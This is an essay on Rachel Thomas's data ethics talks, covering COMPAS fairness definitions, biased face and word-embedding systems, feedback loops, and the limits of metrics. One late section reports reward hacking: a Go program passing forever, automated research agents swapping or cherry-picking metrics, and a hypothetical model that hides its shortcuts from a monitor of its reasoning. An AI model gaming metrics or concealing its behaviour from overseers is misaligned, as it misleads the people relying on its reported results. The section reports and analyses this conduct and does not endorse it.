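# Rachel Thomas's talks and interviews on data ethics, 2017 to 2023

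## Rachel Thomas and her early talks on biased software, 2017 to 2018

Rachel Thomas is a mathematician and programmer who gave talks and interviews between 2017 and 2023 on data ethics, her usual name for the study of the harm caused by collecting data and building software on it. She earned her doctorate at Duke University, worked as an early engineer and data scientist at Uber, and founded fast.ai with Jeremy Howard. The group teaches deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to people who can already code. In 2019 she became founding director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE) at the University of San Francisco, and she was later professor of practice at Queensland University of Technology. In *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read*, Thomas (2025) traces her keynote invitations to a blog she began in 2015. By 2025 she had stepped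 back from AI work to study microbiology and immunology.

The record of her talks is uneven. PyVideo, a catalogue of recordings from Python conferences, lists several, and a long lecture from 2020 has a machine-made transcript. The fullest written account of her most important early talk, a keynote at the software conference QCon.ai in 2018, is InfoQ's *Analyzing and Preventing Unconscious Bias in Machine Learning*, a summary by the software architect Srini Penchikala. Penchikala sometimes reports what Thomas said and sometimes states things without attributing them to her, so the exact wording is not always hers, and the figures from other people's research are third-hand.

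Bias was one of several subjects Thomas discussed in these years. In August 2017 she told The Women in Tech Show, a podcast, how people's prejudices toward one another can enter a machine learning system and produce unfair decisions. She also discussed linear algebra and how to teach it. Her May 2018 interview on the TWIML podcast, *Practical Deep Learning with Rachel Thomas* (episode 138), was mainly about the fast.ai courses and their move from one programming library to another. A speaker biography from IVADO, a Montreal research institute, lists her QCon.ai keynote alongside talks on making code run faster.

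### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

Thomas built the keynote on three case studies. The first was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS is much older than the deep learning her audience had come to hear about. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it as an actuarial tool from the 1990s, now owned by the company Equivant. Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, and the software converts their answers into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

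In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those people did over the next two years. Thomas quoted its best-known result, on how often the software wrongly flagged people who did not reoffend (the false positive rate). InfoQ gives the rates as 45% for black defendants and 24% for white ones. Defendants counted as flagged if they scored above 4, which included the medium band as well as the high one. Some critics thought that threshold too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, still found a significant gap after raising it to 7.

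The software does not use race as an input. Thomas argued that leaving it out protects nobody, because where people live, whom they know and what schooling they had carry much of the same information. The questionnaire partly supports her point, since it includes questions about whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

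The vendor, Equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objected that the journalists had used statistics that ignore base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. The company instead measured how many of the people flagged by the software go on to reoffend. On that test, a high score meant about the same risk whatever the defendant's race, and Chouldechova found the same thing in the Broward County data. Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of teaching notes, states that both claims were correct on the same data.

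In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, with 500 reoffenders in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, the software flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
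| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

The software is equally good at identifying reoffenders in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable. Yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a warning as a similar person in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the software issues more warnings there. Two in five of those warnings are wrong, and the wrong ones are spread among a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

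Chouldechova gives the general rule. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR for the share of reoffenders whom the software misses. Then:

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can vary, and it does whenever the base rates differ. The reoffending rates in Chouldechova's data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, which by itself would make the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was nearer 1.9. Part of the remaining difference comes from the last term, since COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

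Making the false positive rates equal would require a tradeoff. In the example, lowering group A's rate to 17% while keeping warnings 60% reliable would mean catching only about 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's. Changing the reliability of the warnings instead would sacrifice the vendor's kind of fairness.

Dropping the cut-off and giving judges a probability doesn't help either. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for probabilities, which the two groups above can illustrate. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, with both averages the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, they must add up to the number of reoffenders in each group. So 500x + 500y = 500 in group A, and 700x + 300y = 300 in group B. The only solution is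 x = 0 and y = 1, which requires predicting perfectly who will reoffend.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its two-year data set that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova followed ProPublica's filtering, so the 51% and 39% are probably too high as well. The mistake had little effect on the false positive rates, however, so Thomas's figures still hold. The conflict between the two kinds of fairness also remains, because it requires only that the base rates differ.

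Any score whose high ratings were equally reliable for both races, and which identified reoffenders equally well, would have produced a similar gap in false positive rates in Broward County, so the gap alone does not show that COMPAS has a special defect. The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty. Among people who will not reoffend, the average penalty is then higher for black defendants than for white defendants by the difference between the long and short penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If the long penalty is a year longer, rates of 45% and 24% give a difference of about two and a half months. The calculation would be quite different if a high score brought help instead of punishment. Courts use COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole, which is a good reason to lead with the false positive rate,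 as Thomas did.

InfoQ's summary of the keynote does not mention the vendor's defence, but Thomas knew there was a dispute about definitions. A few weeks after the talk, in the fast.ai forum thread *AI/ML Ethics, Biases, & Responsibility*, she recommended a lecture by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on 21 definitions of fairness. In her 2020 lecture *Ethics for Data Science*, she recommended it again and said of the people behind COMPAS that "they're using this different definition of fairness". She added that she knew nobody working on the subject who thought that what COMPAS was doing was right. The remark about definitions is accurate, but it leaves out that no imperfect score can satisfy both definitions while the base rates differ, so a listener could easily conclude that the vendor had merely picked the wrong one.

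### The two-variable model

Thomas's second complaint about COMPAS holds up better. She argued that a complicated system should have to outperform a simple one, and that COMPAS did not. InfoQ reports her as saying that it was no more effective than a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) using two variables. In the 2020 lecture she twice gave the number as three, so that figure is probably not a transcription error.

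The correct number of features is two, but the slip does not weaken Thomas's argument. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple linear predictor with two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which has 137. Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), identifies the two features as the defendant's age and number of prior convictions.

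In 2020 Thomas also repeated the same study's claim that COMPAS was no more accurate than random people on the internet, but that result depends on the test conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under nearly the same conditions and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for the online participants and 65% for COMPAS. They then changed two of those conditions. The original participants, unlike judges, had learned after every guess whether they were right, and about half of the defendants in the sample had reoffended. When the task was to predict violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of defendants, COMPAS was 89% accurate, while participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it.

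So lay people match the software only in favourable conditions. Simple models do better. A standard statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same few facts the participants saw scored 68% on the first task and tied with COMPAS at 89% on the second. A rule predicting that nobody will reoffend would also score about 89% on the second task, which supports Thomas's case for checking a baseline first. However, in data from another risk tool, ten further facts about each person improved the model's ranking of people from least to most risky, so two variables will not always be enough.

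*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* treats the length of the COMPAS questionnaire as a more pressing problem than the dispute over definitions, because typing mistakes and missing answers are common in data that people enter by hand. This is close to Thomas's worry about closed systems. She pointed out that private vendors do not fall under public records laws in the way police departments do, and that courts often let them keep their methods secret.

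### Faces

Her second case study was computer vision. She began with two public failures. In 2015 Google Photos labelled black people as gorillas, and in 2017 a "hotness" filter in FaceApp lightened its users' skin. The systematic evidence came from Gender Shades, a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's.

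According to InfoQ's summary, the error rate was close to zero for light-skinned men and 20% to 35% for dark-skinned women. Among women with the darkest skin, the rates were 25% and 47%, and the higher rate is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers.

Buolamwini and Gebru looked at skin shade and sex together. Thomas remarked in 2020 that comparing men with women, and light skin with dark, separately would not have revealed how badly the products did on dark-skinned women. She put part of the blame on the standard photo collections that researchers train and test on. In one popular collection, only 4% of the images were of dark-skinned women. A product that failed on 35% of those images and on no others would still score 98.6% overall, so its makers might well have thought it was finished.

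More representative photographs are an obvious remedy here, and Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a set of them. COMPAS has no equivalent fix, because data on more arrests would still reflect how police make them.

### Word embeddings

The third case concerned text. A computer has to turn words into numbers before it can work with them. The crudest way is to number the words in a dictionary, but then "cat" and "catastrophe" may get nearby numbers even though their meanings are unrelated. A word embedding instead gives each word a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The software sets these numbers by processing an enormous amount of text, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with arrows pointing in similar directions.

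The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. In an invented two-dimensional example, "kitten" is (3, 1), "puppy" is (2, 1) and "avalanche" is (−1, 3). Kitten and puppy score 7 divided by about 7.07, or 0.99, so they point almost the same way. Kitten and avalanche score 0.

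Directions in the space can also carry meaning. If "Spain" is subtracted from "Madrid" and "Italy" is added, the nearest word should be "Rome". Thomas showed that the same arithmetic produces "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", and that "genius" lies much closer to "man" than to "woman". These examples come from Word2Vec, a ready-made embedding library from Google, and GloVe, a similar one from Stanford. Developers use such libraries because training their own takes a lot of data and computing power, so any flaws in the library carry over into their products.

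The research Thomas described compared groups of words, which is more systematic than comparing single pairs, since those are easy to cherry-pick. Flowers were closer to pleasant words such as "health" and "love", and insects were closer to unpleasant words such as "filth" and "murder", which is uncontroversial. But when the researchers tested names, typically white names were closer to the pleasant words and typically black names were closer to the unpleasant ones.

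Thomas gave two examples of how biased associations in a word embedding can cause harm when software uses them. When Google Translate translated "She is a doctor. He is a nurse." into Turkish, which has a single pronoun for both sexes, and back into English, the doctor became male and the nurse female. In the other example, a restaurant review system ranked Mexican restaurants lower because the embedding had picked up negative connotations for the word "Mexican". The second example is more telling, since a restaurant could lose customers this way and never learn why.

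### Amplification and feedback loops

Thomas argued that biased software can exaggerate patterns in the world as well as mirror them. She cited a study of image labelling in which women made up 67% of the people pictured cooking, but the trained system labelled 84% of the cooks as women. If both figures described the same hundred pictures, the system would have mistaken at least 17 of the 33 men for women.

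This happens because a system scored on accuracy does best by always guessing the more common answer when it cannot tell whether a blurred figure at a stove is a man or a woman. Its guesses therefore make the majority larger than it is in the data. In 2020 Thomas added an example involving job titles, in which women were 14% of the surgeons in the data but only 11% of those the software correctly identified as surgeons.

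In a feedback loop, a system's output shapes the data it later learns from, so the system seems to confirm itself and can make a problem worse over time. In the keynote, Thomas gave the example of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen. Police send more officers to the district with the high forecast. More officers make more arrests, and the arrests go into the records, which raises the next forecast.

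How bad this gets depends on how the police use the forecast. Two districts might have equal crime, but old records show 55 of every 100 arrests in the first. If the department divides its patrols 55 to 45 and arrests follow patrols, the new records will again show a split of roughly 55 to 45. The original error persists and looks like a successful prediction. If the department instead keeps moving patrols to whichever district ranks first, the first district's share of arrests grows with every round. Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because those reports come in whether or not a patrol is nearby.

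Thomas had practical grounds for raising this in 2018. Taser, which held 80% of the American market for police body cameras, had bought two AI companies and was marketing predictive software to police departments. Police in New Orleans had used Palantir's forecasting software for six years without even the city council knowing, so outsiders could not have checked it for a loop.

The people who run a system can sometimes prevent a feedback loop. Thomas's *4 misconceptions about ethics and bias in AI* (2019), an article that continued a conversation from her 2018 keynote at the PyBay conference, describes how the events site Meetup noticed that fewer women than men went to its technology meetups. A recommender trained on that record would have shown women fewer of these events, so fewer women would have gone, and the new data would have led it to show them fewer still. Meetup's engineers anticipated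 this and designed the system to avoid it.

### The questions at the end of the keynote

Thomas closed the QCon.ai talk with questions for engineers to ask about their own projects. These were what bias is in the data, whether outsiders can audit the code and the data, what the error rates are for different subgroups, how accurate a simple rule-based alternative is, how diverse the team is, and what process exists for handling appeals or mistakes. She said that data always has some bias, so it helps to know how the data came about, and that decisions affecting people's lives need a human appeals process.

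The COMPAS dispute shows a gap in this list. An engineer who checks error rates by subgroup may well find them unequal, and the questions don't help decide which inequality to accept. Thomas did say that advanced technology is no substitute for good policy, and she described older American laws against discrimination in employment and credit as imperfect but better than nothing. The appeals question differs from the others because it is based on the assumption that some errors will get past all the checks. It was one item on a list in 2018, and she gave it far more room in her 2020 lecture.

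## Talks of 2019: kinds of bias, the limits of metrics, and harm

In her 2018 keynote, Thomas used the word "bias" for faults as different as an unbalanced photo collection and arrest records that reflect where police patrol. She separated these kinds of bias in 2019, when she returned to PyBay, a regional Python conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, to give the talk *Getting Specific About Algorithmic Bias*. She described it as a series of case studies of different types of bias, with some common misconceptions and steps towards addressing the problem. She did not mention a classification in that description, but in her 2020 lecture she taught one by Harini Suresh and John Guttag of MIT. She found it helpful because each type has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

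### Why more data sometimes changes nothing

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers who seem to have the same problem. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because its original data had too few of them. The other has a program that rates job candidates and rarely recommends women. He also collects more records of women, but the program's behavior doesn't change. It had learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates, and the added ratings reflected the same prejudice.

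The smile detector's fault is representation bias: the data contains too few examples of some of the people or things the system will be used on. Thomas's examples were the face products tested in Gender Shades, and ImageNet, a huge photo collection that researchers use to train and compare image software. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Programs trained on it are worse at recognising a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India than in one from North America or Western Europe. The remedy is to collect the missing pictures, and Thomas added that this should be done with the consent of the people in them. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a proportional sample may not be enough. If a group makes up 5% of the population, such a sample contains few of its members, so the engineer may need to include more of them than their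 share of the population.

Measurement bias arises when the recorded data is a poor stand-in for what the engineer wants to know, particularly if it is poorer for some groups than for others. Thomas's example was a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who searched health records for factors that predict a stroke. The top predictor was an earlier stroke and the second was cardiovascular disease, as one would expect. The next four were accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis, which make no sense as risk factors. These turn up in the records of people who go to the doctor a lot, and so does a stroke diagnosis. Someone who had a stroke and stayed at home would not appear in the data as a stroke patient.

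Suppose towns A and B each have 1,000 people and 50 strokes. In A, 90% of stroke patients reach a doctor, and in B only 60% do, so the records contain 45 strokes from A and 30 from B. A program that learns from those records will rate people in A as 50% more likely to have a stroke, although the risk is the same in both towns. With ten times as much data, the counts would be 450 and 300, and the error would be just as large.

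Suresh and Guttag describe this with two functions. The function s selects the people who go into the data, and t converts what one wants to know (Y, whether a person had a stroke) into what was recorded (Ŷ, whether the person has a diagnosis). Collecting more data changes only s. To change t, the engineer has to find a better label, for instance by examining a random sample of people whether or not they sought care.

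Historical bias is present even when the data is complete and accurate, because the problem is in the world the data describes. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate, but Suresh and Guttag ask whether it should return that proportion. Collecting more photographs cannot answer that question. Suresh and Guttag would leave the judgment to a range of people, including those affected, and they note that Google had already raised the proportion of women in its results.

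Thomas used COMPAS as her example of historical bias because she saw bias as part of both the history and the present state of American criminal justice. More data will not remove that bias, so she advised engineers to talk to people who know how the system works. She recommended a conference tutorial that the statistician Kristian Lum organised with Elizabeth Bender, a former public defender, and Terrence Wilkerson, an innocent man who was arrested and could not afford bail.

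Suresh and Guttag classify COMPAS as an example of measurement bias instead, because it uses arrests as a record of crime, and police watch some communities more closely than others. The categories overlap, so both labels can be right, but they call for different remedies. A better record of who commits crimes would largely fix measurement bias. If the bias is historical, COMPAS could still give people from poor neighbourhoods higher scores even with a perfect record, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

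The full framework has three more categories. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that differ, as when a blood test for diabetes means different things in different ethnic groups. Evaluation bias comes from an unrepresentative test, which hides a product's failures. Deployment bias comes from using a tool for a purpose its makers did not intend, as when a judge uses a prediction of future crime to help set the length of a sentence.

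### Metrics as stand-ins

The stroke study was also the first case in a broader argument, which Thomas set out in a blog post of 24 September 2019, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*. On 30 October she presented the argument at a Stanford workshop on measuring AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises the workshop's talks. She then expanded the post into a paper with David Uminsky, the director of her university's Data Institute, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020).

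The argument starts from the claim that a metric is nearly always a proxy. People count citations to gauge how much influence a paper has had, and count the students taught to gauge what students understood. These proxies can be useful as long as little depends on them.

Once something depends on a metric, people start trying to change the number directly. This is Goodhart's law, which Thomas quoted in its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, after central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it. The relationship usually broke down once the banks adopted the target.

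Thomas and Uminsky finally apply their argument to AI. Training a neural network means searching for parameters θ that make a cost J(θ) as small as possible, so in deep learning a measure is the target by definition. Software is also extremely good at this kind of search, and they conclude that AI heightens any risks of optimising a metric.

The definition is correct, but it does not show that the results will be bad. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then people who score 4 points above average are, on average, 2 points above average in quality, and those who score 10 points above average are 5 points above. The overstatement grows with the score, yet the highest scorer is still the best choice available. For optimisation to produce the paper's "far from optimal" outcomes, there must be some way to raise the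 score without raising the quality, and many of the paper's cases are about people who found one.

### Hospital waiting times and automated essay grading

The most detailed case, which does not involve AI, is the English health service's use of hospital targets in the 2000s. One target covered waiting times in emergency departments. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the effects. Some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances because, as Thomas explained in 2020, that time did not count towards the target. Others put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, or cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency department.

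Queuing the ambulances delays the start of the clock, and renaming a stretcher changes only what the hospital can report. Cancelling operations may actually shorten emergency waits, but it harms patients whom the target leaves out. Bevan and Hood compare this with Soviet factories, whose managers met production targets by neglecting whatever the plan did not measure.

Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients in less than four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had waited less than that. By patients' accounts, 31% waited too long, about three times the official 10%. Some of the gap may come from faulty memories or disagreement about when a wait begins, rather than from hospitals gaming the target. The figures also don't show whether waits were shorter than before the target existed, so the target may have done some good even if it invited cheating.

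According to Thomas, at least 22 American states used software to grade essays. The software mainly measures things a computer can count or check, such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement, and it cannot judge creativity. Critics wrote programs that produce gibberish full of sophisticated words, and the grading software gave it high marks.

Thomas also cited a study that compared machine and human grades on the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. The machine gave students from mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, and the researchers suspected that these students were using chunks of memorised text. It gave African American students lower marks than the human graders did. Because the study used the GRE, it is indirect evidence about the machine grading that schools use.

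The two results also call for different explanations. Memorising impressive passages is a form of gaming. Gaming would not explain the African American students' lower marks. If the human graders were right, those marks look more like measurement bias, in which the countable features of an essay are a worse guide to its quality for one group than for another.

A metric can also harm people who refuse to cheat. After American education policy made test scores the main way of judging teachers, teachers and principals in several states altered their students' answers or scores. When an honest teacher took over such a class, the scores fell back to normal and the teacher seemed to have made the class worse. Some of these teachers lost their jobs. Companies can also harm themselves by pursuing a metric. Wells Fargo treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting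 relationship, and its staff, under intense pressure, opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Thomas used this as an example of a short-term number displacing a long-term aim.

### Three remedies and their costs

"I am not opposed to metrics," Thomas wrote, and the paper with Uminsky proposes three ways of keeping them in their place.

The paper recommends using several metrics together, because it is harder to game them all at once. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The paper also recommends combining numbers with qualitative accounts from users. Nobody can foresee everything users will experience, so nobody can choose all the right metrics in advance. Another recommendation is to document how a data set was created or what a model is for.

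The third is to involve the people a metric will affect. Thomas wrote that most teachers could have predicted what would follow from judging them on test scores. At the Stanford workshop she warned that genuine inclusion is hard to measure. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, would have scored well on a count of consultations. It had held one with Indigenous people that produced 14 recommendations. Its final 1,500-page report mentioned the consultation numerous times but included none of the recommendations.

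These precautions are sensible, but they leave a good deal unsettled. Much of Thomas's own case against biased software depends on metrics, since researchers exposed the failures of facial analysis products by comparing error rates. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* faces the same difficulty. It recommends that auditors use metrics, because companies want to demonstrate improvement and a moral judgment needs a baseline. But it also warns that Goodhart's law applies to audits. A company that knows which fairness measure an auditor will use can tune its product to that measure.

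The remedies also take time and money. *Building less-flawed metrics* describes the ideal metric as free, understandable, fair, incorruptible and immediate, and notes that many properties of metrics are in tension. Interviewing patients would have revealed the ambulance queues, but it is slower and more expensive than using a hospital's own log.

Using several metrics also leaves open what to do when they disagree. Clifford Chance still has to weigh its seven criteria against each other to set a single bonus. Bringing in the people affected may sharpen the disagreement. In predictive policing, as Suresh and Guttag note, the police may care most about missing few dangerous people, while residents may care most about not being wrongly flagged by the software. Thomas's third remedy includes both groups but doesn't settle whose view should prevail, which was also the unanswered question in the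 dispute over COMPAS.

### Later evidence on AI systems and metrics

Thomas and Uminsky were mainly interested in systems that mix human and software behaviour. They mentioned only briefly that software can exploit a measure by itself, which researchers call reward hacking. In one imitation of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, the computer player learned to pass forever. Later evidence about reward hacking is not part of Thomas's argument and concerns systems that did not exist when she gave these talks.

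In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. They used a puzzle about rows of coloured shapes, which they invented so that it could not have been in the programs' training data. They found no evidence that the programs deliberately misused metrics, such as by reporting only the flattering ones. But a program's choice of metric could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the options, and sometimes a program replaced the metric the user had asked for.

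When selecting what to report, both programs also favoured experiments that did well on the test data, even if the earlier results were weak. This inflates the results even when nobody intends to cheat. If twenty methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, the best score will typically be close to 73%. A reader who sees only that score will overestimate the method. An automated auditor given only the finished papers detected the various faults with 51% accuracy, little better than guessing, but reached 74% when also given the logs and code. This supports Thomas's advice not to rely on the number alone.

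Goodhart's law would apply more directly to a measure that developers use in training. For example, a developer might check a model's written reasoning for shortcuts and penalise every one it mentions. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it took 100 shortcuts and mentioned 80 before the training, then took 90 and mentioned 40 afterwards, the number the developer sees would fall by half, while the real number would fall by only a tenth.

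Some specialists in testing AI have proposed remedies much like Thomas's. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that standard tests of a model's answers reveal little about what happens when people use the model at work or in school. They call for field trials and for the public to help decide what to measure.

Thomas has since applied the argument to schools. In *I Don't Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child* (2026), she objects to reading lessons that replace whole novels with short passages and tests of separate skills, and she thinks many AI teaching products make this worse. She notes that the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost daily fell from 27% to 14% between 2012 and 2022. The decline fits her argument, but teenagers also acquired smartphones in those years, so it can't show that testing was the cause.

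### Harm and workplace practice at TWIMLcon

In October 2019 Thomas joined a panel at TWIMLcon, a machine learning conference, on how companies can put responsible AI into practice. The other panellists were Guillaume Saint-Jacques, who worked on fairness at LinkedIn, and Parinaz Sobhani of the investment firm Georgian Partners. TWIML (2019) released the discussion as episode 310 of its podcast, and the moderator, Khari Johnson, wrote about it for VentureBeat.

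Saint-Jacques argued for paying more attention to harm and less to bias. He said all algorithms may be biased to some degree, but they can cause very different kinds of harm. Thomas agreed, calling bias an important issue but only one part of overall harm. She mentioned algorithms that had wrongly cut people's health benefits or got teachers fired.

An audit for bias compares groups, so a program that wrongly cuts off one patient in twenty in every group will pass. The audit also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. A film recommender and a benefits system might have the same error rate, but only the benefits system can leave a disabled person without care. Saint-Jacques's point therefore changes which systems deserve scrutiny first. Comparisons between groups are still necessary, because an average can hide harm to a small minority, as it did with the face products.

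Thomas's main practical suggestion was the ethical risk sweep, which she took from a toolkit by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. A team schedules regular reviews of what could go wrong with its product and decides beforehand what to do about mistakes. She also passed on an idea from Alex Feerst, who led trust and safety at the publishing platform Medium, to have engineers and designers work with trust and safety staff. Engineers and designers tend to live in what Thomas called "a bit more optimistic world", while trust and safety staff see how products fail because they deal with abuse and complaints.

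Sobhani gave an example of what an engineer with the right experience can notice. She had worked with a company whose software detects plagiarism, and as a non-native English speaker she saw that it might wrongly flag people writing in their second language. She concluded that teams need a wider range of professional backgrounds, perhaps including a sociologist or a lawyer, as well as a mix of sexes and ethnicities.

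Offstage, the panellists differed on ethics checklists. Sobhani thought checklists work if a team fits them to its product and defines which groups it needs to protect. Saint-Jacques cared more about a company's values and worried that a completed list gives "a sense of false confidence". LinkedIn therefore keeps monitoring its systems after release and runs experiments, since users may disagree with a team that believes its product is fair.

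Thomas took a position between them. She recommended a checklist by the data scientists DJ Patil and Hilary Mason, which includes the question "Have we listed how this technology can be attacked or abused?" In her view, a checklist is a useful reminder within a larger process, and a team still has work to do after ticking every box. This fits her argument about metrics, because a company can also make the number of ticked boxes a target. These practices are of little use if companies ignore them, however, and Johnson also reports that the research group AlgorithmWatch had found little adoption at Facebook and Google of the ethics guidelines that the engineering association IEEE published in 2018.

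The panel also discussed customers who expect software to be perfect. Sobhani said that systems built on probabilities may never be right every time, so they need guardrails. Saint-Jacques wanted better public education. Thomas put more of the responsibility on the sellers, saying that buyers often believe AI is completely accurate and that companies have a duty not to oversell it. A public agency that believes the sales pitch has little reason to pay for a way to correct errors.

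## The 2020 data ethics lecture: recourse, accountability and disinformation

By the time of the TWIMLcon panel, Thomas had a job that let her choose speakers as well as give talks. The University of San Francisco launched CADE in August 2019 as part of its Data Institute, and the foundation of craigslist founder Craig Newmark paid for the center's first year. In *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, Thomas (2019) promised seminars, courses, fellowships and a policy workshop. She also said CADE would not write its own AI principles because there were plenty already.

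Other people gave many of the public talks at CADE. Deborah Raji, a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, opened the seminar series on 19 August with a talk on how audits can make companies change their products. The program in the University of San Francisco's *CADE Data Ethics Seminar* lists Thomas only among the people giving the welcome. Ali Alkhatib and Brian Brackeen spoke that autumn. At CADE's tech policy workshop in November, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory and the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot spoke about disinformation. Thomas had planned her own disinformation talk for 7 November at the Exploratorium museum in San Francisco. She announced it in *Concerned about the impacts of data misuse?* (2019), under a title that described the threat as bigger than "fake news".

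Her 2020 lecture, *Ethics for Data Science*, was one lesson in fast.ai's deep learning course, and Jeremy Howard put students' questions to her. Thomas began with three cases that she wanted people to know even if they watched only five minutes. One was the feedback loop in YouTube's recommendations. Another came from Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, who found that a Google search for her name brought up an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record, though she had never been arrested. Sweeney then checked more than 2,000 names and found that typically black names drew such advertisements disproportionately often, whether or not the person had a record. Thomas used the remaining case, about home care in Arkansas, to introduce recourse, meaning a working way to get a wrong or harmful decision changed.

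### The Arkansas care cuts

Thomas took the case from an investigation in The Verge. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and bathe. Arkansas paid for a carer, and a nurse had given Dobbs 56 hours a week, the most the program allowed. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32 hours. Her condition had not improved, but the state had begun using an algorithm to set the hours instead of letting assessors decide.

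The algorithm came from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. It used about 60 of the assessor's answers to sort people into categories through a kind of flowchart, and the state decided how many hours each category received. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalled nurses telling people, "It's not me; it's the computer."

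De Liban learned that there was an algorithm only after he sued in federal court in 2016. During questioning, he asked Brant Fries, interRAI's president, to work out which category one of the plaintiffs, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. Fries looked over her numbers, and after a break a lawyer for the state admitted that the state had used the wrong calculation and said it would restore her hours. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

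Arkansas had an appeals process, although Thomas told her students it had none. Lecher reports that of 196 people who appealed at one point before the ruling, nine won, and most of those were Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. A patient who doesn't know how the software codes her illness cannot argue that it was miscoded, and the official hearing the appeal may not know either. Idaho had built its own formula for home care and called it a trade secret. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union described officials there who felt that questioning a result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". These details strengthen Thomas's point, since a state can offer appeals and still catch almost none of its errors.

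Her claim that a bug caused the cuts is more misleading. She counted Dobbs among the bug's victims, but Lecher does not show how much of Dobbs's cut came from the coding error. Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, but he denied that the omission was an error, since New York used the same version. The losses were also much more widespread than that. In a separate state case, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order stopping the reductions.

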